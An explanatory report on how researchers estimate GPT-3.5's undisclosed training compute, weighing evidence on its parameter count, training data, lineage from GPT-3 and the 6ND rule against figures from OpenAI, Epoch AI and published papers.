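# How researchers estimate the training compute of GPT-3.5 and other undocumented models

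## What is unknown about GPT-3.5 and why forecasters want a figure

GPT-3.5 is a family of language models that OpenAI released during 2022, between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). The first version of ChatGPT ran on it. OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3 gave the size of the model, the amount of text it learned from and the number of arithmetic operations that training took. OpenAI published none of these figures for GPT-3.5. People who study the pace of AI progress most want the number of operations, so they infer it from indirect evidence. The same methods apply to any other model whose developer doesn't publish this number.

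### The quantities involved

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model was trained on 300 billion tokens in total and that the English Wikipedia contains about 3 billion.

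For models of this period, nearly all of that work happened in pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training that then adapts the base model to a purpose, such as following instructions. Brown and colleagues put the usual fine-tuning dataset at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, which is very little compared with 300 billion tokens of pretraining data.

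The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Our World in Data, a statistics site, equates with a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second.) For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues multiplied 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens, then by six operations per parameter per token, to get 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. They also express this as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning that a machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years. Even this figure, the firmest in this report, was calculated rather than measured, and it excludes the model's attention operation, which Brown and colleagues say is typically less than 10% of the total.

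### Between GPT-3 and GPT-4

For GPT-4 the position is worse, since OpenAI has released no compute figure. The outside estimate in common use, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and it appears in the table *Compute-intensive models*. That is 67 times GPT-3's compute, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. GPT-3.5 has to fit somewhere in this gap:

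| | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Orders of magnitude below GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A model at 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Midpoint on a logarithmic scale | 2.6 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 | 0 |

It is a fairly safe inference that GPT-3.5 belongs in the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because its test scores fall between theirs. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic, Brown and colleagues recorded 36.5 for GPT-3, while OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 64.1 for GPT-3.5 and 80.9 for GPT-4. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description, the three scores are 79.3%, 85.5% and 95.3%. GPT-3.5 is therefore a little over 60% of the way from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on DROP but under 40% on HellaSwag. The test conditions also differed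 somewhat between the two papers, and better methods can raise a score without extra compute. The scores are much better evidence for the order of the three models than for any particular compute figure.

### Which models the name covers

"GPT-3.5" is a label for several models, and OpenAI attached it to some of them only after the fact.

| Model | Public from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | The base model, good at completing computer code |
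| text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | A version of code-davinci-002 with fine-tuning to follow instructions |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | A successor to text-davinci-002 with a different kind of fine-tuning |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 1 March 2023 | A later, much cheaper model for chat |

OpenAI released the first two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, in March 2022 without using that name. It presented them as the latest versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its line of programming models, and gave most of the announcement to a new feature for editing and inserting text. A forum post from the time, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, dates the release to 15 March and also describes it as an update to GPT-3. A customer who used text-davinci-002 that summer had good reason to think it was GPT-3.

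OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on November 28, 2022. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) described it as a new member of the GPT-3 family and part of what the company "calls the 'GPT-3.5 series.'" ChatGPT followed two days later. Around the same time, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers that listed text-davinci-002 under GPT-3.5, with code-davinci-002 as its base. AIwire (2022) noted that the company had not previously announced GPT-3.5. Outsiders had therefore been testing a new base model under the name GPT-3 for more than eight months. Any score from that period labeled "GPT-3" may belong to a model with a different training history, so it needs checking before it is used in a comparison of compute and performance.

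Even people who studied the model closely made mistakes of this kind. Before *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* appeared on the forum LessWrong, its author had spent months discussing odd behaviour in text-davinci-002 and blaming it on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. When better-informed people did not contradict this, the author took their silence as confirmation. But OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to a comment below the post, which drew on the new index, the company had fine-tuned that model on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters scored highest, and had used RLHF only for text-davinci-003. Beliefs about the model's size and compute can spread in the same way.

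If text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both derive from code-davinci-002 and differ mainly in fine-tuning, one pretraining run accounts for almost all the compute used to train the three models, and an estimate for one also applies to the other two.

The same may not be true of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described it as the same model that ChatGPT used and said it cost a tenth as much as the company's existing GPT-3.5 models. The lower price could come from a smaller network. It could also come from more efficient serving, and OpenAI credited "a series of system-wide optimizations" for a 90% fall in ChatGPT's costs since December. The price alone does not show which explanation is right, so gpt-3.5-turbo needs its own name and compute estimate.

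The public can no longer run new tests on the older models. OpenAI scheduled text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 for retirement on 4 January 2024, so later researchers have only the scores recorded before then.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI has said little publicly about how it made GPT-3.5. In its post introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that the chatbot came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022 and was trained on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It described the series as models "trained on a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021" (quoted in AIwire). According to its documentation, text-davinci-002 was trained on data up to June 2021. In 2023 OpenAI added that GPT-3.5 had been a first "test run" of a rebuilt training system, and it published some of GPT-3.5's test scores in the GPT-4 report.

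None of these facts supplies a quantity needed to calculate training compute. The length of the run is unknown because there is an end date but no start date. The post mentions Azure but doesn't give the type or number of chips. The data cutoff shows that OpenAI added newer text than the web pages in GPT-3's training set, which went up to 2019, but not how much. The parameter count is also missing.

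OpenAI withheld some of these details deliberately, as one exchange on its forum shows. Below *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, OpenAI's announcement of the March 2022 release, a user asked whether the new davinci model had the same 175 billion parameters as the old one. A reply written on the company's behalf said that it could not share the exact size of the dataset, but that the model had learned from data as recent as June 2021. The reply did not address the parameter count. Secondary sources have since supplied a figure. *Products and applications of OpenAI*, a copy of a Wikipedia table, lists 175 billion parameters for GPT-3.5 and "Undisclosed" for its compute. The parameter figure may be right. OpenAI kept the davinci name and price, which is some evidence that the size had not changed much, but does not confirm the figure.

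The GPT-4 report explicitly withholds details of model size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. Its charts of performance against compute use a scale on which GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can see how much less compute the other models used than GPT-4, but cannot work out the absolute figure for any model.

### Two meanings of compute

Estimates of GPT-3.5's compute can refer to two quantities, and confusing them can produce an error as large as the uncertainty in the estimate.

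Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, including the training of any earlier model it was built on. It excludes experiments and failed runs.

Effective compute is the amount of compute that a stated reference method would have needed to match the model's performance. It is higher than the training compute if the developer's method was more efficient than the reference, and lower if it was less efficient.

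Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model, and that cleaner data and better training methods make it as good as a model that would have taken 10^24 FLOP with GPT-3's methods. Its training compute is 4 × 10^23 FLOP, but its effective compute is 10^24 FLOP when GPT-3's methods are the reference. A different reference would give a different effective compute.

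Excluding experiments can also change which of two models appears to have used more compute. The title of Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* refers to the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments for both models are included.

### What forecasters do with the figure

Forecasters most often use compute figures to plot trends. Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,500 models going back to 1950, and Our World in Data includes GPT-3.5 in a dataset that compares language models' performance with their training compute. One model hardly affects a trend over seventy years, but GPT-3.5 matters a great deal to OpenAI's own path between 2020 and 2023. If compute had grown at a constant exponential rate between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, it would have reached about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP in March 2022. If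 GPT-3.5 took about 10^24, OpenAI's largest known runs grew by only half an order of magnitude in the first 22 months and then by 1.3 orders of magnitude in the next twelve.

A second use is to work out how much capability each tenfold increase in compute buys. There is good reason to expect a regular relation of some kind. OpenAI's researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, by fitting a power law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Test scores behave less smoothly than loss, and here the position of GPT-3.5 makes a large difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the GPT-4 report gives GPT-3.5 70.0% and GPT-4 86.4%, a gap of 16.4 points. If GPT-3.5 took 10^24 FLOP, that works out at about 12 points per factor of ten. If it took 2.6 × 10^24, the midpoint in the table above, the rate is about 18. A forecaster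 who extends the trend to the next factor of ten inherits that difference in full. (Neither rate could hold for long, of course, since the exam stops at 100%, and some of GPT-4's gain presumably came from better methods.)

Comparing GPT-3.5 with legal thresholds requires a much less precise estimate. Epoch AI notes that some regulatory frameworks set a threshold at 10^23 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25. GPT-3.5 predates these rules, but it is familiar, so it helps people picture which models a threshold would cover. An estimate of 10^24 would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to put GPT-3.5 on the wrong side of either threshold.

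Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates by how far off they might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. A factor of 30 is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is most of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a speculative estimate for GPT-3.5 would add little to what the figures for those two models already imply.

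Researchers can improve the estimate in four ways. They can establish whether OpenAI trained the model from scratch or built it on GPT-3, multiply its probable size by its probable training data, count the chips and the days they ran, or estimate the compute that its test scores would usually require.

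## Was GPT-3.5 trained from scratch or built on GPT-3?

OpenAI could have built GPT-3.5 by further training GPT-3, its existing model with 175 billion parameters, or by training a new model from scratch. If it started from GPT-3, the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP used to train that model counts towards GPT-3.5's total. The starting point also affects how much new text OpenAI must have used to reach any given total. The public evidence makes it very unlikely that GPT-3.5 is a lightly adapted GPT-3. It leans towards a new model trained from scratch, but OpenAI has never said so outright.

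### Three hypotheses and their cost

OpenAI may have lightly fine-tuned GPT-3, training it briefly on examples of good answers or good code. It may instead have continued GPT-3's pretraining, using next-token prediction on a large new body of text. Or it may have trained GPT-3.5 from scratch, starting from random parameter values and reusing at most some of GPT-3's data and software.

The arithmetic below assumes that GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 175 × 10^9, or about 1.05 × 10^12, FLOP per token. Training on 100 billion tokens takes about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on a trillion takes about 1.05 × 10^24.

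| Hypothesis | New training (FLOP) | Total, with GPT-3 where it counts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning of GPT-3 | about 5 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens | 1.05 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| Continued pretraining on 1 trillion tokens | 1.05 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| From scratch on 300 billion tokens | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| From scratch on 1 trillion tokens | 1.05 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^24 |

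For a fixed amount of new text, training from scratch uses less total compute than continued pretraining, whose total includes the compute used to train GPT-3. A new model of GPT-3's size trained on 300 billion tokens would have about the same total as a lightly fine-tuned GPT-3. So researchers often can't tell from the total alone whether a model was trained from scratch or built on GPT-3.

OpenAI could also have started from a descendant of GPT-3, such as a version of Codex. If that version had 175 billion parameters and had been trained on another 100 billion tokens of code, the starting point would be 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP rather than GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23. This is a variant of continued pretraining, and it doesn't change the estimate much.

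### Counting the base model

A model's training compute includes the compute used to train any earlier model it was built on, so the table counts GPT-3's compute in the total for any model derived from it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to filling in the organisation's database, gives the same rule for pretrained base models and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

Adding up the training compute of related models, such as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, would overstate how much OpenAI used, because the sum would count their shared base model several times.

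*Compute-intensive models* applies the rule to a more recent model, which AI Singapore, a research programme, made by continuing to pretrain Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 200 billion tokens. The entry adds about 8 × 10^22 FLOP for this to the base model's 7.93 × 10^24, an increase of 1%. The size of the increase depends mostly on how long the base model was trained. The same 200 billion tokens would have increased GPT-3's total by two thirds, because GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens, while Llama 3.1 70B was trained on 15 trillion.

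Epoch AI identifies fine-tuning partly by how developers describe their work, but developers use the term loosely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper introducing Codex, uses "fine-tune" to describe training GPT models on code for 100 billion tokens, a third of the length of GPT-3's pretraining. This report would call that continued pretraining. Even if someone at OpenAI called GPT-3.5 a fine-tuned GPT-3, its training compute would therefore remain very uncertain.

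### How little fine-tuning usually adds

InstructGPT is the closest comparison for the light fine-tuning hypothesis. OpenAI made it from GPT-3 and described it in March 2022, the same month the first GPT-3.5 models appeared. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that first training the 175-billion-parameter model to imitate answers written by people, using about 13,000 prompts, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. Training the version that also learned from human ratings took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The first row of the table above is based on this figure.

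Google produced three more cases in 2022 by further training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model already trained on 780 billion tokens.

| Model | Base | Extra training | Share of the base model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, imitation only | GPT-3 | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 0.13% |
| InstructGPT, with human ratings | GPT-3 | 60 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% |
| U-PaLM | PaLM | 1.3 billion tokens | 0.16% |
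| Flan-PaLM | PaLM | 512 chips for 37 hours | 0.2% |
| Minerva | PaLM | 26 billion tokens | 8.5% by chip time, 3.3% by tokens |

Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, made U-PaLM by training PaLM a little longer on its original data, using tasks that involved filling gaps in a passage as well as continuing it. Flan-PaLM is PaLM trained further on instructions and answers for many tasks. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made Minerva, a model for mathematics and science, by training PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics.

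The estimate that Minerva's training took 8.5% of PaLM's compute comes from *Compute-intensive models* and is probably too high. It divides Minerva's chip-hours (1,024 chips for 29 days) by PaLM's 8.4 million, which is accurate only if the chips were equally busy in both runs. But Lewkowycz and colleagues trained Minerva on much smaller batches of text than Google had used for PaLM, and small batches tend to leave chips idle. The chip count may also be too high, since Google names these machines by their cores and each chip has two. The 6ND rule doesn't depend on the number of chips or how busy they were. Six operations times 540 billion parameters times 26 billion tokens is 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3.3% of PaLM's compute. Chip-hours also give a higher estimate than tokens for U-PaLM, which ran on 512 chips for about five days. That is 0.7% of PaLM's chip-hours, but U-PaLM's training used only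 0.16% as many tokens.

Even at 8.5%, fine-tuning on this scale would raise GPT-3's total compute only from 3.14 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. To reach 10^24, OpenAI would have had to add 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's pretraining compute and about 130 times the larger InstructGPT figure. If GPT-3.5 took about 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI must have done a large new pretraining run of some kind.

That argument works for the operations actually performed, but it is much weaker for effective compute, because a little extra training can have large effects on test scores. Tay and colleagues found that a U-PaLM trained with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP matched a PaLM trained with 2.5 × 10^24 on average across 26 language tasks, a saving of 2.35 times. If GPT-3 had gained as much from similar treatment, its effective compute would have risen to about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, most of the way to 10^24, with almost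 no extra computation. Minerva's gain was narrower but larger, with a score of 33.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 8.8% for PaLM. An estimate of 10^24 FLOP based on test scores therefore can't by itself rule out light fine-tuning.

### Evidence against light fine-tuning

The most useful evidence that doesn't depend on a compute estimate is the date at which each model's training data ends. dao-ai's *模型* ("Models"), a partly Chinese copy of OpenAI's documentation from 2023, gives June 2021 for code-davinci-002 and October 2019 for GPT-3. These dates seem to describe pretraining data rather than fine-tuning examples added later, because the same page still gives October 2019 for text-curie-001, a smaller GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. If so, code-davinci-002 learned from a body of general text that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

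A second piece of evidence comes from a lawsuit that authors brought against OpenAI over Books1 and Books2, two collections of books used to train GPT-3. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) stated that it had also trained GPT-3.5 on subsets of these collections, and quoted its own witness's testimony in support. A model that only inherited GPT-3's parameters would not have needed more training on the same books. This isn't conclusive, because Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of GPT-3's pretraining data into InstructGPT's fine-tuning to stop the model losing older skills. Together with the later data cutoff, though, it suggests that GPT-3.5 was trained on a broad mixture of text, and not just briefly on code or following instructions.

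The context length, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is weaker evidence. The documentation copied by dao-ai lists 2,048 tokens for GPT-3. For code-davinci-002 it lists 8,000 in one table and 4,000 in another, so at least one of these is probably a limit OpenAI set for its customers rather than a property of the network. Both figures are well above GPT-3's. GPT-3 has a separate learned vector for each position in its context window, so a longer window needs new vectors and some training to make them useful, but that training can come late. For example, Apple pretrained a language model with a window of 4,096 tokens and then continued with one of 8,192, according to the entry in *Compute-intensive models*. We would therefore expect a longer window if the model were new, but it is also compatible with continued pretraining, and perhaps even with a fairly short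 extension of GPT-3.

Code-davinci-002 could also insert text into the middle of a passage, which GPT-3 as first released could not. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to do this by cutting documents into three pieces and moving the middle piece to the end, so that a model learned to write the middle from the text on both sides. They trained models of eight sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without such documents. Models trained on these documents from the start learned to insert text and were just as good at ordinary left-to-right prediction as models trained without them. Fine-tuning a finished model to insert text took significant extra compute to reach a similar level.

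This looks like a good argument that OpenAI built the ability into a new pretraining run, but Tay and colleagues report that about 0.1% extra training was enough to teach PaLM to fill in blanks. The two findings may not conflict, because Bavarian and colleagues ran the generated code against tests and compared it with code from models pretrained for the task, while Tay and colleagues mostly showed examples of a much larger model filling in blanks. Still, the PaLM result means that insertion alone can't rule out a modification of GPT-3 that took little extra compute.

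### Continued pretraining or a new start

Most of the observations above fit both remaining hypotheses. GPT-3.5's newer training text (up to June 2021), longer context window and ability to insert text could all come from training GPT-3 on several hundred billion more tokens, or from training a new model from scratch. Less evidence distinguishes between the two.

The best evidence is the "test run" remark in OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that over two years it had rebuilt its "entire deep learning stack", meaning its training software and methods, and had designed a supercomputer with Azure. It said it had trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of this system "a year ago", then found and fixed some bugs, and that GPT-4's training run was unusually stable as a result.

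If OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a rehearsal for GPT-4, training from scratch makes more sense. A rehearsal should test the early part of a run, when the parameters are still close to random. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained by the same method, and a run that started with GPT-3's parameters, produced by the old software, would have fitted badly into that series. Still, this is an inference about motive. Continuing to train GPT-3 for several hundred billion tokens would also have tested the chips, the network and most of the software, and OpenAI might have preferred that if it wanted a model it could sell.

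The sources also seem to disagree about when training ended. "A year ago" means about March 2022, and OpenAI's post on ChatGPT says the model finished training in early 2022. But ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1 & 2 datasets* (2025) quotes a March 2024 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company stopped training on the two book collections "in late 2021, after the training of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5". The lawyers later revised the letter but didn't change this part. Perhaps pretraining ended in late 2021 and fine-tuning continued into 2022, or one of the accounts is imprecise. The discrepancy doesn't favour either hypothesis, but it does affect estimates of how long the training run took.

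OpenAI's index of models for researchers weakly supports the same conclusion as the "test run", that GPT-3.5 was trained from scratch. OpenAI has taken the index down, but *GPT-3.5*, a page of notes, preserves its opening line and original address. In the index, OpenAI named code-davinci-002 as the base of text-davinci-002 but named no parent for code-davinci-002 itself, which suggests that it had none. However, an index meant to help researchers tell one product from another might well have left out an older ancestor, and the opening line's "blend of text and code" also fits GPT-3's text followed by a great deal of code.

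The OpenAI documentation page that dao-ai copied describes the Codex models as descendants of GPT-3 and lists code-davinci-002 as the most capable of them. Read literally, this means that GPT-3.5 descends from GPT-3, but the description probably dates from 2021, when it was true of every Codex model, and stayed on the page as OpenAI added new ones. The page also lists code-davinci-002 under GPT-3.5, with a different context length, so nobody seems to have checked it for consistency. The description would be the strongest evidence for continued pretraining if there were good reason to think that OpenAI wrote it with code-davinci-002 in mind.

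Some outside accounts also trace GPT-3.5 back to GPT-3. Rickard's *GPT Lineage*, following a 2022 analysis by the researcher Yao Fu, presents code-davinci-002 as the result of combining Codex with InstructGPT's instruction tuning. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's index, which lists code-davinci-002 as the base model and places the instruction tuning after it. Such accounts are reconstructed from product names, release dates and model behaviour, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence that GPT-3.5 descends from GPT-3.

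OpenAI's earlier work on Codex is more informative, although it offers some support for both answers. The company had already reused GPT-3 models of up to 12 billion parameters by training them on 100 billion tokens of code. But *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, starting from a pretrained model did not improve the final results. They suggested that the new dataset was so large that the head start stopped mattering. They still started from GPT-3 because the models converged faster. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect that reusing GPT-3 for a much larger run on new text would save time, but not necessarily produce a better model.

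The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is consistent with both hypotheses. A model holds a learned vector for every token in its vocabulary, so a developer who switches to a completely different vocabulary can't simply continue training the old parameters. A new vocabulary would therefore have been strong evidence that GPT-3.5 was trained from scratch. But OpenAI's public tokenizer library, tiktoken, lists code-davinci-002 as using the vocabulary of the earlier Codex models, which is GPT-3's vocabulary plus some tokens for runs of spaces. (The added tokens reduce the number needed to represent code by about 30%.) GPT-3's parameters would have been easy to reuse with this vocabulary. However, developers often keep a tokenizer for a new model because it works. GPT-3 itself uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, a far smaller model that can't have supplied its parameters. The shared vocabulary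 is therefore only weak evidence against training from scratch.

The books also fit either explanation. A team might select part of an old collection for a new training mixture, perhaps after removing duplicates or poor copies. It might also reuse part of the collection during continued pretraining to help an existing model retain what it learned from older material. Lewkowycz and colleagues did this with Minerva, drawing 5% of its training mixture from PaLM's original data.

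Training from scratch is the better explanation, mainly because of the "test run", but continued pretraining remains a serious possibility. OpenAI could settle the question with a brief statement.

### What a total near 10^24 can and cannot show

If researchers knew for certain that GPT-3.5 took 10^24 FLOP to train, they could rule out light fine-tuning, but they still could not tell whether OpenAI continued GPT-3's pretraining or trained a new model from scratch. Reaching that total would have taken about 650 billion new tokens in the first case and about 950 billion in the second. Both are plausible amounts of text for a lab in 2021, so researchers would need to know the number of tokens from another source.

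Nobody has established GPT-3.5's total training compute that firmly. *Compute-intensive models* gives 2.578 × 10^24 FLOP and labels the figure "Speculative", which means the true value could be 30 times lower, or 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than GPT-3 took, so GPT-3.5 could even be a lightly fine-tuned GPT-3. The entry also names no base model, while those for U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva all name PaLM, but the blank may only mean that Epoch AI doesn't know of one.

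Researchers who estimate compute by multiplying chips by days usually assume that OpenAI ran a long new pretraining job on a large cluster. That assumption makes the estimate large, so it would be circular to use the estimate as evidence that the job took place.

Not knowing whether GPT-3.5 was trained from scratch or built on GPT-3 adds little uncertainty to the compute estimate. For a given new run, building on GPT-3 adds the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. If the new run took 10^24 FLOP, this raises the total by 31%, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. If it took 2.578 × 10^24 FLOP, the increase is 12%, or 0.05 orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about the number of training tokens can easily be several times larger than either increase.

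## Estimating compute from model size and training data

Researchers usually estimate training compute with the 6ND rule, which multiplies about six operations by the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). The rule is accurate enough for this purpose, but OpenAI has not published N or D for GPT-3.5. Outsiders have a reasonable guess for N but almost no direct evidence for D.

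### Where the six comes from

A language model computes its prediction in a stage called the forward pass. For each token, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter.

Training also needs a backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this involves two calculations, each requiring about as many operations as the forward pass. One finds how the error would change if the parameter changed, and the other finds how it would change if the incoming number changed, which the training program needs to continue to the previous layer. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass uses four operations per parameter, and the two passes together use six. The program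 then adjusts each parameter, but this adds negligible compute because it happens only once per batch of text, which can contain millions of tokens.

The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with the earlier ones in the passage. The compute needed for these comparisons depends on the length of the passage rather than on the number of parameters. *CWM* (2025), a paper introducing a model for research on code, derives the number of operations per token as 6 × context length × width × number of layers, where the width is how many numbers the network uses to represent a token as it passes through the layers. GPT-3 has a context of 2,048 tokens, a width of 12,288 and 96 layers, which gives 1.4 × 10^10 operations per token. The parameters account for 1.05 × 10^12, so attention adds about 1.4%. Even if OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 throughout with a context of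 8,000 tokens, the longest in its documentation, attention would have added only about 5%.

The rule reproduces GPT-3's published total exactly because Brown and colleagues used the same rule to calculate it, so the match is a weak test. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) provides a better one. It counted the operations layer by layer for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and its totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure. The gap is wider for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while DeepMind's own counts are 5.76 × 10^23 in the original Gopher paper and 6.3 × 10^23 in the Hoffmann paper. An error of 25% matters little when the token count could be wrong by a factor of five.

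D is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats, which can differ greatly from the size of the dataset. The two are easily confused. For example, *Compute-intensive models* lists 2.49 trillion training tokens, and therefore 2.05 × 10^24 FLOP, for FLAN, a 2021 Google model built on the pretrained 137-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT. But the passage it quotes gives 2.49 trillion as the size of the text collection and doesn't say that the model saw all of it. Hoffmann and colleagues list only 168 billion training tokens for LaMDA, which would mean about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 15, even though Google published details about the model.

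### Evidence that GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters

The main evidence for GPT-3.5's parameter count is the name "davinci". OpenAI used it for the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, gave smaller versions other names, such as "curie", and kept "davinci" in the names of all three GPT-3.5 models of 2022. This suggests that the GPT-3.5 models were the same size as the original davinci, so *Compute-intensive models* says that the count "may be 175B".

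OpenAI did not always use the name "davinci" this way. In 2023 it replaced the curie and davinci base models, which differed in size, with a single model called davinci-002. OpenAI's documentation page *davinci-002* lists the price as $2 per million tokens, a tenth of what text-davinci-003 had cost. A model that cheap, replacing both curie and davinci, may well have had far fewer than 175 billion parameters. By then "davinci" seems to have meant a place in the product range rather than a particular size. The name is a better guide to size for the March 2022 models, which OpenAI sold as updates to davinci at the same price.

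Price is a poor guide to a model's size. OpenAI first charged for GPT-3 in September 2020, at $40 to $80 per million tokens depending on the plan, according to *The GPT-3 Family*, an archived list of models. By March 2023, text-davinci-003 cost $20 per million tokens. If price were proportional to size, text-davinci-003 would have between a quarter and half of GPT-3's parameters. But prices also fall because chips and software improve, competitors appear, or a company wants more customers.

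Comparing two models at the same moment removes some of these influences. At its launch, gpt-3.5-turbo cost $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*. If size explained the whole difference, gpt-3.5-turbo would have about 17.5 billion parameters. But if the 90% fall in ChatGPT's running costs, which The Decoder (2023) also reported, came entirely from better software, it could explain the same difference without any change in size. The price is therefore compatible with any size from about 17.5 billion to 175 billion parameters.

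### Microsoft's withdrawn figure

In October 2023, *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers, appeared to provide the missing parameter counts. The paper compared a small model for writing code with several larger ones, and a table in its first version listed text-davinci-003 at 175 billion parameters and gpt-3.5-turbo at 20 billion. Microsoft is OpenAI's close partner and hosts its models, so many readers took the second figure for a leak.

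Singh and colleagues withdrew the paper within days. In their notice, they called the parameter count for ChatGPT "inappropriately sourced conjecture" and said they had no direct knowledge of it and had relied solely on one article, which they had failed to cite. The Korean blog xdots (2023) reports that the revised version on Microsoft's website lists the count as "Unknown".

People who cite this episode sometimes mix up the two figures. *Compute-intensive models* notes that the paper gave GPT-3.5 as 175 billion parameters, and that the authors reportedly retracted this because they did not know the parameter count. But the notice concerns ChatGPT, which the table listed at 20 billion. Singh and colleagues never retracted the figure for text-davinci-003, and the abstract still says the models they compared ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. However, they cited no inside source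 for the text-davinci-003 figure and probably inferred it from the davinci name like everyone else, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

### Why gpt-3.5-turbo is a poor guide

The best technical evidence about any of these models also concerns gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated the model's width from the probabilities it assigned to different tokens in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Their initial estimate was between 4,600 and 4,650. Errors in the data can only raise this estimate, and developers tend to choose powers of two, so they concluded that the true width was probably 4,096. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters.

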